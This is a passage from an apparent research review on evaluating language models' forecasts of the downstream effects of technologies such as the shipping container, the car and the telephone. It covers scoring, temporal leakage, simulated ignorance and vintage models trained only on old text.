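World trade grew about sevenfold in real terms between the early 1960s and 1990. A forecaster who had predicted this growth as an effect of the container may not deserve full credit, because governments were also cutting tariffs. Bernhofen and colleagues cite one influential study that found tariff cuts more than three times as important as cheaper transport in explaining the growth of trade among rich countries. The container's share can't be measured directly, because nobody can observe the world of 1990 without containers. Levinson wrote in his book on the container that its importance to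 the world economy was "impossible to quantify".

Bernhofen and colleagues disagreed and tried to estimate it for trade between 157 countries from 1962 to 1990. They first compared pairs of countries that both had container facilities with pairs that didn't yet. On this comparison, containers increased trade between the early adopters, mostly rich countries, by about 1,240% over fifteen years. But countries that expected more trade may have adopted containers sooner. So the researchers also compared goods that fit in containers with goods that don't, among countries already using containers, and found a difference of only 17.4%.

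The smaller figure is more likely to reflect a causal effect, because the two groups of goods had been growing at more similar rates before containers arrived. But it leaves out any benefit that both groups shared, such as better-run ports. A 1956 forecast of a 20% increase in trade would have been about right by the smaller figure and too low by a factor of around 60 by the larger.

It is probably best to score whether an event happened separately from what caused it. If a forecast says that shipping containers will increase trade, researchers can check directly whether trade grew. To test the causal claim, they can ask forecasters to predict an observable comparison, such as whether trade in goods that fit in containers will grow at least 10% more than trade in goods that don't. Where no such comparison exists, they can score the forecast against the full range of credible estimates of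 the effect, though a very wide range can't distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

### When does a vague prediction count?

Scoring a forecast by counting the documented effects it matches rewards vagueness. A forecast that "the container will change port cities" is bound to come true. A forecast that "New York will lose at least half its registered dockworkers by 1976" is much more useful because it could easily be false, but it will match fewer documented effects.

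Li and colleagues found signs of this in a study of research ideas. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how closely a later paper matched each idea's problem, method and specific content, and the researchers set a minimum score for a match. About 41% of the vaguest ideas matched a later paper, compared with about 21% of the most specific. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, had at least one match in 95% of its sets of five ideas, while the larger GPT-4.1 had one in 76%. Both models are now old. Qwen2.5's ideas were vaguer, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of its lead came from that vagueness.

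People also find matching difficult. In an earlier version of the study, eight people judged whether ideas matched papers, and their agreement was only 0.135 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

New forecasts should state in advance who or what will change, in which direction, by how much and by when. Researchers can't reword old predictions, but they can measure how loosely judges match them to real effects by adding invented ones. Suppose they mix 20 invented effects of the shipping container with 20 real ones, without telling the judges which are which. The judges match the model's list to 12 real effects and five invented ones. The invented effects never happened, so loose matching seems to produce a match about a quarter of the time. If that is also true of the real effects, the model predicted only about nine of them, and its recall falls from 0.6 to about 0.47.

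### Should large effects count for more?

Recall counts every effect equally, so a model with a recall of 0.6 could have predicted Chilean salmon farms and American exports of waste paper but missed both the loss of dock jobs and the rise of Asian manufacturing. Suppose two of the 20 documented effects are large enough to deserve 30% of the weight each, and the other 18 share the remaining 40% equally. A forecaster who predicts 12 small effects has a higher recall than one who predicts both large effects and four small ones (0.6 against 0.3), but a lower weighted recall (0.27 against 0.69).

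There is no neutral way to choose the weights. Weighting effects by their dollar value would make the growth of trade dominate the score, but a docker would have cared more about the jobs. It makes most sense to choose weights for a particular decision, such as whether a city should rebuild its piers, and to have the people affected help set them before seeing any forecasts. Researchers should also publish the unweighted scores, so readers can see whether the weights change which forecaster scores best.

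The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast doesn't depend on the size of the effect. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance that dock jobs will fall gets the same score whether they fall by 5% or 95%. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that being good at yes-or-no questions doesn't make someone good at handling situations where a few extreme outcomes matter most. In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) describe and reject the view of Tetlock and colleagues that forecasting tournaments can still provide information about extreme risks.

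Asking how large the effect will be would help whichever of them is right. A forecaster could give separate probabilities that dock jobs will fall by at least 10%, 50% and 90%, or name a figure that she thinks the loss has a 25% chance of exceeding. Lee and colleagues asked models for figures of this kind in the game FreeCiv, and outcomes exceeded them 56% of the time at the longest range. For historical measles outbreaks in the United States, outcomes exceeded them 82% of the time after 20 weeks. In both cases the models underestimated how large the outcomes could be, an error that would matter a great deal for a technology like the container.

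### Has anyone built a benchmark?

As of December 2026, no published benchmark appears to score language models on the downstream effects of historical technologies, but several test related abilities. *ForeSci* (2026) gives models the research literature up to a past date and checks their judgments against later papers, but only for AI research. *FinRipple* (2025) covers how the effects of an event spread from company to company, but only in financial markets. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) scores whether models can predict if AI policies will have positive or negative effects on particular groups, but it covers recent policies and does not test long chains of effects.

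*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026) surveys research on forecasting with language models in finance, weather, health, energy and operations. It excludes commentary that contains no forecast anyone could score. Many of the answers that models give about downstream effects are commentary of this kind.

A proper benchmark would need carefully checked lists of effects for dozens of technologies, including some that failed, because otherwise a model that predicts a great transformation every time would look impressive. It would also need models that don't already know what happened. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained only on old text and suggests retrospective forecasting as future work.

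## Can a model be tested on history it has already read?

A current language model might give an impressive answer if asked to predict the effects of the telephone as if it were 1876. But its training data probably includes histories of the telephone and descriptions of Pool's study, so the answer may just be recall, as with the car and the suburbs.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains the answers to a test. It is a risk in any backtest on events from before the model's knowledge cutoff, even if the questions are new. For example, a model could learn from a novel set in a suburb that American cities spread out. Contamination is one kind of temporal leakage, which includes any way that information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the forecaster.

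### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy is simulated ignorance, which means telling the model to answer as if it knew nothing after a given date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The models, all of which now have successors, included GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the questions, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the nine knowledge cutoffs, so every model could have read the answers. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model could have. The researchers told the models to use only information available before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets.

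Without the instruction, the models had an average Brier score of about 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the later ones, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, 91% for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, simulated ignorance should work especially badly for the car and the telephone, which people have been writing about for more than a century.

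Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference once they had the instruction. The three models specially trained to reason were worse at simulating ignorance. Their gap was 0.086 when they answered directly and 0.097 when they reasoned first, compared with 0.064 and 0.067 for the other six. Yet slightly more of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events (98.8%, compared with 98.2% for the others). Li and colleagues think the training rewards both correct answers and tidy arguments, so the models learn to argue towards an answer they remember. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the comparison includes only three specially trained models.

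Sometimes the leak was obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was supposed to answer as of the start of 2023, stated as certain that a new country would join NATO that year, and it cited votes in the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that had not yet happened. Other cases are impossible to judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated that perhaps 10–20% of wars reach a lasting ceasefire within a year, then gave Russia and Ukraine a 4% chance of one by January 2024. The written reasoning doesn't show whether the low figure came from sound judgement or from memory.

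### Were the later questions simply harder?

People found the older and later questions about equally hard, so a leak is a more likely reason than difficulty for the models' worse scores on the later ones. Metaculus users scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the later ones, counting only forecasts from each question's first two weeks. Li and colleagues compare this difference of 0.011 with a gap of 0.13 for the models, apparently measured without the instruction. With the instruction, the models' gap was still about six to nine times the human gap.

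Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better (0.21 against 0.23), so forecasting skill alone does not explain DeepSeek's lead on the late-2024 questions.

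This doesn't prove that DeepSeek remembered the answers, because its training data also included news from October and November, which would help anyone guess what would happen in December. But the researchers had told both models to ignore everything after January 2023, so using that news would break the instruction too. Each model's scores also worsened suddenly at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. This is better evidence that the models remembered answers, since the benefit of having read recent news should fade gradually. Difficulty therefore explains very little of the gap.

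### Other ways the answer gets in

Li and colleagues recommend testing models only on questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff. For third-order effects, that could mean waiting decades. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this restriction also doesn't stop every leak.

Published cutoff dates are unreliable, because developers offer them as guidance for users and don't guarantee that the model has no later information. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no information about a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This might have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. A model's release date is a safer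 limit, unless the company later adds facts to the hidden instructions that the model receives with each question.

Search tools leak more information from after the cutoff. A page dated 2019 may have a newer sidebar, or its owner may have updated it without changing the date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions that had already resolved. For 71% of them, at least one page contained important information from after the cutoff, and for 41% a page directly gave the answer. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%. Forecasts had a Brier score of 0.24 when based on clean pages and 0.10 when based on the leakiest ones (lower is better). Leaks were most common for the oldest cutoffs, 2021 and 2022, because there had been more time for those pages to be updated.

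The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds three defences to the date filter. It uses a language model to remove results that mention later events, puts date limits on its other data tools, and blocks websites that would report the outcome. But Paleka and colleagues point out that removing an updated article also removes whatever it originally reported, which might have misled an honest forecaster. Search engines also rank old pages using what people care about now, and no filter can catch this because the pages really are old. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic.

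The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows the test is taking place in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could yet have confirmed a yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, were easy to answer for reasons like this.

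Finally, a model can copy human forecasts. Users of the prediction site Manifold began betting in May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that had read their odds could match the crowd without any forecasting ability of its own. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving models the crowd's forecast and scoring how much they improve on it. With old technologies, historians mostly quote the forecasts that came true, so a model that repeated Bell's 1878 letter about telephone exchanges would look farsighted only because historians had already picked it out as a good forecast.

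Paleka and colleagues admit they have no proof that these flaws changed any published result. The later audit provides much of the missing evidence for search.

### Measuring the leak

If researchers can't prevent leakage, they may be able to estimate its size and correct the score. The usual check compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) applied it to five leading models, using only questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the answers could have been in the training data, but four of the five models still failed the check because they did better on the earlier questions, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score relative to human forecasters.

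The reason is that models know more about the world just after their cutoff than about the world a year later. This recency advantage is legitimate, but a backtest score mixes it with skill and leakage, and Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate the three. If a model averages 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.12 to 1, and adding more questions doesn't narrow the range. Some of the 52% gap that Li and colleagues found may therefore come from recency.

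Zhang and Stadie also calculate how much a partial memory helps. They treat a leaked forecast as an honest one moved some fraction *w* of the way towards the true outcome. Suppose a model's honest forecast is a 40% chance that a city will build a metro, and the city builds it. The honest Brier score is (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the true outcome, it becomes 70% and the score falls to 0.09, a reduction of three-quarters. In general, the leak removes a share *w*(2 − *w*) of the honest score, so a *w* of only 0.3 removes 51%.

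Leaks therefore matter most when an outcome was surprising and the training data covered it well. The downstream effects of famous technologies meet both conditions. For example, few people in 1900 expected the car to empty city centres, and many have written about it since.

Researchers can't estimate the leak from the backtest alone. One option is to compare the tested model with a control model that could not have seen any of the answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tested model scores 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, so it gets worse by 0.08. The control gets worse by only 0.03 on the same questions, and that change must be due to recency. The remaining 0.05 is the estimated leak. Adding it to the tested model's 0.12 gives a leakage-adjusted score of 0.17 on the older questions. The other option is to look for a sudden jump in the tested model's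 score at its cutoff, which requires fewer assumptions but measures the leak only near that date.

Zhang and Stadie checked these methods by deliberately creating a leak. They trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments) of text, including invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's reports gave the outcomes. A single report improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 reports by 0.063. The jump method found the leak at the right date but estimated its size at 0.052, about twice the true average of 0.024. The estimate was too high partly because most of the outcomes were "no", and learning them made the model lean towards "no" on later questions too.

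They then tested commercial models and found one clear sign of leakage, a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. Five other models looked contaminated on the simple comparison but showed no significant leak after adjustment. The tests could reliably detect only leaks of roughly 0.05 to 0.1 or more, so smaller ones may have gone undetected.

This is probably the best available method for questions near a model's cutoff, but it doesn't yet work for a test on the telephone. Every current model's cutoff falls more than a century after the telephone's early effects, so there is no jump to look for. The control would have to be a vintage language model, trained only on text written before those effects appeared, and it would have to lose accuracy over time in the same way as the model under test. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as a control,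 they found an apparent leak of 0.055, although they had found no significant leak with the better-matched control.

### Better prompts and frozen archives

Some researchers are still trying to make simulated ignorance work. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, wrote 689 questions whose answers depend on an event after the model's supposed cutoff but don't mention that event. A similar question might ask about office rents without mentioning the pandemic. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve results on these questions with recall-based prompting. Before answering, the model states its supposed cutoff in one sentence, then briefly recalls relevant facts from before that date, with their years.

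This raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the rate fell to 25.1%, perhaps because longer reasoning draws in more information about later events. Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B, another old model, whether 900 historical events had happened, giving it cutoffs up to nine years before each event, so the correct answer was always no. Recall-based prompting raised the success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%.

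These tests measure whether a model acts as if it doesn't know about later events. A model that denies that the Battle of Waterloo took place hasn't forgotten it, and Li and colleagues found that models could avoid mentioning later events while still benefiting from knowing about them. Asai and colleagues didn't score any forecasts, so to show that recall-based prompting works for forecasting, someone would have to repeat Li and colleagues' comparison with the new prompts and see whether the gap closes.

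In an earlier paper, *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), Zhang and Stadie describe a stricter system that splits the reasoning behind a forecast into separate claims, checks when each became knowable, and makes the model try again using only claims that were knowable by the forecast date. This should catch the votes in the NATO example, but it may not catch a model that gives extra weight to the permitted facts that turned out to matter.

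Another approach is to let models search only a fixed archive. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replayed 216 questions from the betting site Polymarket, using an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. The archive enforces the date limit, so the models can't bypass it. Searching improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine small open models tested, with the largest improvement from 0.234 to 0.179. It improved forecasts about sport and awards but worsened those about entertainment, where the models treated fans' excitement as evidence that a song would reach number one.

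The archive prevents leaks through search but not through the models' memories, although Ye and colleagues say that their design closes both leaks. The models couldn't remember the outcomes only because the models predated the events, so each new model will need new questions. The researchers also used hindsight to choose questions, keeping only those where the archive strongly supported the side that eventually won. This excludes cases where the discussion pointed the wrong way, so the results probably overstate how much searching helps. Half the forecasts were also for markets that closed within about three weeks.

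A similar archive of newspapers from before 1900 would be useful for testing forecasts about the telephone, but any current model's training data already includes accounts of the telephone's later effects.

### Hindsight in the tester

A test could be unfair even to a model that knew nothing after 1876, because the people who design the test know what happened and are prone to hindsight bias, which makes past events seem more predictable than they were. The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Israeli students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. On average, students who weren't told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance and a Gurkha victory 21%. Those told that the British won gave that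 outcome 57%, and those told falsely that the Gurkhas won gave that outcome 38%. Across all the events, being told an outcome raised the probability students gave it by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. This is the human version of simulated ignorance, and it hardly worked, because the average increase was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students who knew the outcome had to guess how students who didn't know it had answered, and they overestimated by 8.7 points.

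FORRT, an open-science group that tracks repeat studies, lists one successful replication and two failed ones on its page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The successful replication, of the second experiment, had 890 participants and an effect of 0.6 standard deviations. Hindsight bias is probably real, though its size is less certain.

Hindsight can influence which technologies testers choose for a backtest of downstream effects. They are likely to think of the telephone, the car and the shipping container, and unlikely to think of videotex. If only ten of every 100 new technologies transform daily life, a model that always predicts a transformation would score 100% on a test of those ten but only 10% on a test of all 100. A fairer test might cover every invention shown at the 1876 exhibition in Philadelphia, where Bell demonstrated the telephone.

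Hindsight also affects the wording of questions. Paleka and colleagues describe a dataset built from news reports in which one question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. They judged that more than 90% of the dataset's questions were ones nobody would have asked in advance. A question about container shipping and Chilean salmon would have the same flaw. Adding equally specific questions about things that didn't happen would not fix this, because those would be just as strange. Testers would do better to take questions from documents of the time, such as parliamentary debates about motor cars.

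The list of "true" effects may be the hardest part to fix. Fischhoff's students also rated how relevant each fact in the account was to the outcome. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British won gave it 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas won gave it 4.1. Historians who know that suburbs grew may likewise find the car's role obvious and pay less attention to effects that faded or that other causes cancelled out. Vintage language models can't solve any of these problems, because they remove only the model's knowledge of the outcome.

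### What a backtest on 107,615 papers can show

Tao, Thelwall and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?*, ran one of the largest backtests on the effects of research. They asked GPT-5-mini, Qwen-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 to score how much impact each of 107,615 biotechnology papers published between 1980 and 2015 would have on technology, then compared the scores with how often patents had cited each paper. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

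Patents had already cited most of the papers in the sample, and the other 20,000 were drawn at random from 463,573 uncited papers. Tao and colleagues corrected for this by counting each uncited paper about 23 times when calculating the main correlations. GPT-5-mini's scores for impact within ten years of publication did best overall. Their correlation with patent citations was 0.49 in pharmacology and 0.06 in business and management. Papers with scores in the top third of the range were 10.6 times as likely as randomly chosen papers to be in the top third for citations.

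The researchers queried the models in April and May 2026, when even the newest papers were more than ten years old. A model could have produced these correlations in at least three ways. It may have identified useful research from the title and abstract, which is the ability a research funder would want. It may have used training data showing that a particular paper became famous. Or it may have retained nothing about the paper but used training data about how the field turned out. For example, a model given a 2012 abstract about a bacterial enzyme that cuts DNA has already been trained on text about the gene-editing industry that followed. Hiding the authors and journal would reduce the second problem but not the third.

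The errors suggest that GPT-5-mini wasn't just reproducing memorized citation counts. It gave fairly low scores to papers in *Bio/Technology*, one of the journals that patents cited most, and high scores to papers in the *Chinese Bulletin of Life Sciences*, which patents almost never cited. It may have been responding to language that sounded technical and practical. But when the researchers averaged the results by field, the correlation rose to 0.895. We would expect this if the model had learned which fields later produced patents, although a well-informed biologist in 1985 might have guessed many of them too. Tao and colleagues compared the models mainly with random selection, so we don't know whether they would outperform a simple rule based on each field's past record.

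Tao and colleagues acknowledge that leakage could have inflated the results, and they call for tests on future outcomes before anyone claims that the method can forecast. The correlations show that current models can sort old papers by their later use in patents much better than chance. They are weak evidence that the same models could do this for papers published next year, and even weaker evidence about social effects, since a patent citation shows only that an inventor or examiner thought a paper relevant.

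The researchers could run a better test without waiting ten years, because they also asked the models for two-year impact scores. They could collect these scores and the simple rule's forecasts now for papers published after each model's cutoff, then check both against patent citations in 2028.

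## Do models trained only on old text solve the problem?

Telling a modern model to ignore what it learned in training closed only about half the gap that Li and colleagues measured. Developers of vintage language models train them only on text written before a chosen date to try to keep out later knowledge. The AI researcher Owain Evans proposed using such models for backtests in a talk called *Vintage Large Language Models*.

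Two vintage models, Talkie and TypewriterLM, are both tiny by current standards. Talkie, released in April 2026, has 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its developers knew of no larger vintage model (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). TypewriterLM has 7.2 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*).

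### How to build a model from old text

Developers first need text with reliable dates. Talkie's corpus includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Its developers ended it at 1930 because American copyright has expired on works published through that year. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from scanned books in Harvard's library, whose catalogue lists a year for each. For journals and annual reports, however, that year may be when the series began. TypewriterLM could state that Czechoslovakia was founded in 1918, which its developers traced to a late volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882.

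Dating books is even harder when they carry no dates. For *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on Chinese books written before 1840. An earlier attempt had dated many books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. That method placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth century, because his surname is also the name of a dynasty.

The next step is to turn scanned pages into text. Conventional recognition software makes many mistakes, which weaken models trained on its output. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, such a model achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcribers make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts into the old text.

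Developers then have to remove anything that later editors added, such as introductions, footnotes and library stamps. Talkie's makers trained a filter to spot documents containing word sequences that don't belong to the period. Liu deleted paragraphs that mentioned later emperors or modern publishers, but one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

At this stage, the model can only continue a piece of text. Developers normally teach a model to answer questions by using examples written by modern people or AI systems, which would bring modern knowledge back in. Levine and colleagues instead took their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar old books. But they then used one Claude model to rate Talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that AI feedback gave it some modern habits. After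 this training, a smaller version wrote in the style of internet lists.

A judge model trained on modern text poses a more serious risk for forecasting. It might favor the answer that cars will spread cities out because its training text describes this happening. TypewriterLM's developers reduced this risk by building every answer from the words of an old source passage, plus a few basic words such as "the" and "this".

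### What does it mean for an event to be surprising?

Researchers often check a vintage model's cutoff by measuring surprisal, which is high when the model gives the text a low probability. Suppose that after "The council voted to build a new", a model gives "bridge" a probability of 1/4 and "airport" a probability of 1/64. Surprisal is the number of times we halve 1 to reach the probability, so "bridge" has a surprisal of 2 bits and "airport" has 6. To score a whole description, researchers add the surprisal of its parts and divide by its length in bytes. In English, a byte is roughly one letter or space.

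Levine and colleagues tested their model on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Events after 1930 were more surprising to the model than earlier ones. Surprisal rose most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. TypewriterLM's developers found the same pattern with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. Average surprisal rose from 1.14 bits per byte before the cutoff to 1.61 after it for Talkie, and from 1.24 to 1.60 for TypewriterLM. Llama 3.1, an older model trained on modern text, showed no such rise over the same centuries.

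This is good evidence that the filtering mostly worked, but it doesn't locate the cutoff precisely, because surprisal mostly measures how much text about a period the model was trained on. Liu trained two small models on the same Chinese books and gave one of them 2.7% more text, mainly court records from after 1820. In the model without the extra text, surprisal relative to a modern model was 33% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. In the model with it, the increase was 16%. Surprisal also began rising in the 1820s, about two decades before the intended cutoff, because the court chronicles in the main corpus stop in 1820.

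A model's surprise at a description of an event is even less informative about forecasting. A description can be surprising because it contains an unfamiliar name or a new word such as "television", even if the event was easy to foresee. The TypewriterLM test also scored the phrase giving the year, and "1965" is an unusual number in a book from 1913.

A forecast has to compare alternatives. Suppose "Families left the city for the suburbs" has a total surprisal of 40 bits and "Families left the suburbs for the city" has 43. The 3-bit difference means the model treats the first sentence as eight times (2³) as probable as the second. But this compares how likely someone is to write each sentence, not how likely each move is to happen. People in 1913 may have written about moving to the suburbs because some families were already doing it, estate agents advertised it, or it worried them. Neither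 Levine and colleagues nor TypewriterLM's developers report such comparisons.

### Can the models recall what they should know, and nothing else?

TypewriterLM's developers also asked several vintage models directly about the events. They used 1,744 questions that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could answer correctly. Under the strict standard, a vintage model had to give the right year and add something true that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard didn't require the year. These are the results for the versions trained to answer questions:

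| Model | Cutoff | Recall before cutoff (strict / relaxed) | Recall after cutoff (strict / relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

The low figures after the cutoff don't show that the training data was free of later text. TypewriterLM failed the strict standard on 94% of events before 1914, many of which its corpus must have covered, so it could also have read about later events without being able to recall them. Talkie's strict recall was only 2.9% before its conversational training, which suggests that the test depends heavily on how well a model answers questions.

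Talkie's makers found leaks that would look negligible on this test. A smaller version clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal laws of the 1930s. The 13-billion-parameter model also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

The questions in this test are about what an event was and when it happened, not what a technology led to. The growth of suburbs took decades and has no founding date, so a test built from timelines is a poor way to find out whether a model was trained on text about it.

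### Weak models and small leaks

If Talkie failed to predict the suburbs, this wouldn't show that they were unforeseeable in 1930, because the model may just be too weak. On a set of hard school science questions, Talkie got 36% right and TypewriterLM 28%, where guessing would get about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of Talkie's size, got 52%. Unfamiliar modern language explains some of this gap. When TypewriterLM's developers rewrote a test of everyday common sense in old-fashioned prose, their model improved from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B fell from 66% to 54%, which still left the modern model 14 points ahead.

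For a better-controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on web text, with the same design and amount of computing. Talkie did worse on average, especially on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the knowledge gap. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, reports that Talkie also has trouble when it must write its own answers, even just to fill in a missing passage. Forecasting a third-order effect is probably harder, because it requires several steps of reasoning.

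The corpus is also an incomplete record of what people knew. Evans notes that much practical engineering knowledge was never written down, and that what we keep from the past depends on what we care about now. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth pass on a warning that the models inherit the biases of the archives that survived and were digitised. A livery stable owner in 1913 may have had a good idea of what cars would do to the horse trade, but Harvard's library is much less likely to hold his opinion than an engineer's.

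A successful forecast could be just as misleading, because the model may have seen text from after its cutoff. If only 0.01% of Talkie's corpus came from after 1930, that would be 26 million tokens, enough for about 50,000 short newspaper articles. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, a single report of an outcome measurably improved a model's forecast of it. The two leaks traced in TypewriterLM both came from long-running American government publications, which might also report on new roads and car ownership. Liu found four books, 0.05% of the Chinese corpus, that were probably written after 1840, and concluded that none of the tests on the model would have detected them.

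For now, the models' weakness is probably a bigger problem than leaks of later text, since most of them can hardly recall the history they were meant to learn. Leaks are likely to become the bigger problem as the models grow, because larger models can learn more from a few stray pages. TypewriterLM's developers also expect leaks to be harder to prevent at larger scales. Levine and colleagues already plan much larger versions of Talkie and estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text.

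### An experiment that would help

The telephone would be the natural technology to test because we know so much about what people predicted for it. But the model would need a training cutoff before 1876. TimeCapsuleLLM meets that requirement, but it couldn't properly recall a single event from before its cutoff.

Testing a model with a 1913 cutoff on the car is more practical. By then there were plenty of books about cars, but mass ownership, national road building and most car suburbs were still to come. Researchers should also test other technologies that were new at the time, including disappointments such as the passenger airship and the gyroscopic monorail.

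The model would list the effects it expected, then give probabilities for precise questions at each step. Examples include whether most American families would own a car by 1930, whether the federal government would pay for a national road network by 1940, and whether the largest cities would hold a smaller share of their metropolitan population in 1950 than in 1910. Researchers should also ask each question in reverse, since giving 70% to both growth and decline is not a coherent forecast.

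The prompts also need careful wording, because a question about "urban sprawl" would give away part of the answer. *AI Like It's 1930* (Bilder, 2025) proposes a similar experiment on scientific discovery and would ban from the prompts any term or idea that appeared after the cutoff.

To interpret the results, researchers would need at least two checks. They could first ask the model how railways had already changed London and Chicago. If it can't answer, a failure to predict the car's effects is weak evidence that no one could have foreseen the suburbs. They could also train a copy of the model on the same corpus plus a few pages about the car's later history. If those pages improve its score a lot, even a small undetected leak of later text could explain a good result.

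Models should be compared with human forecasts from around the date of their training cutoff, ideally published just after it so that they aren't in the training data. A 1913 model's training data may include Wells on the spread of cities, for example, and the model could simply repeat his predictions. Wise's collection of American predictions from 1890 to 1940 is a good source because it covers effects as well as inventions. For Talkie, researchers could use the eighty-year forecasts that the *New York Times* commissioned in 1931. According to Scientific American's *The Future Is Now*, the contributors included Henry Ford.

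Few of these forecasters gave probabilities, so researchers could compare them with the model only on whether each forecast got the direction right. They should also compare both with a simple rule that extends existing trends. If the model got 26 of 40 directions right and the forecasters got 22, the difference could easily be luck. A convincing result would probably need hundreds of questions about dozens of technologies.

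As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment. Levine and colleagues intend to measure how forecasting improves with model size, and Göttlich and colleagues mention election forecasting as a goal for vintage models. TechToken predicts combinations of technologies but not their social effects. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 240 people talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and guess how it would judge moral situations. Those who talked to Talkie became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral. The study measured people's beliefs today and didn't score any forecasts.

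A more recent cutoff would avoid some of the difficulties. Finance researchers have already trained small models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. A model that stopped in 2007, the year of the first iPhone, would have far more clean text to learn from than one that stopped in 1913. Researchers could ask it about smartphones, then ride-hailing apps, then the collapse in the price of New York taxi licences. But they could check only about two decades of effects, and some effects, such as the growth of the suburbs, took longer than that.

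## What happens when models are asked to list consequences?

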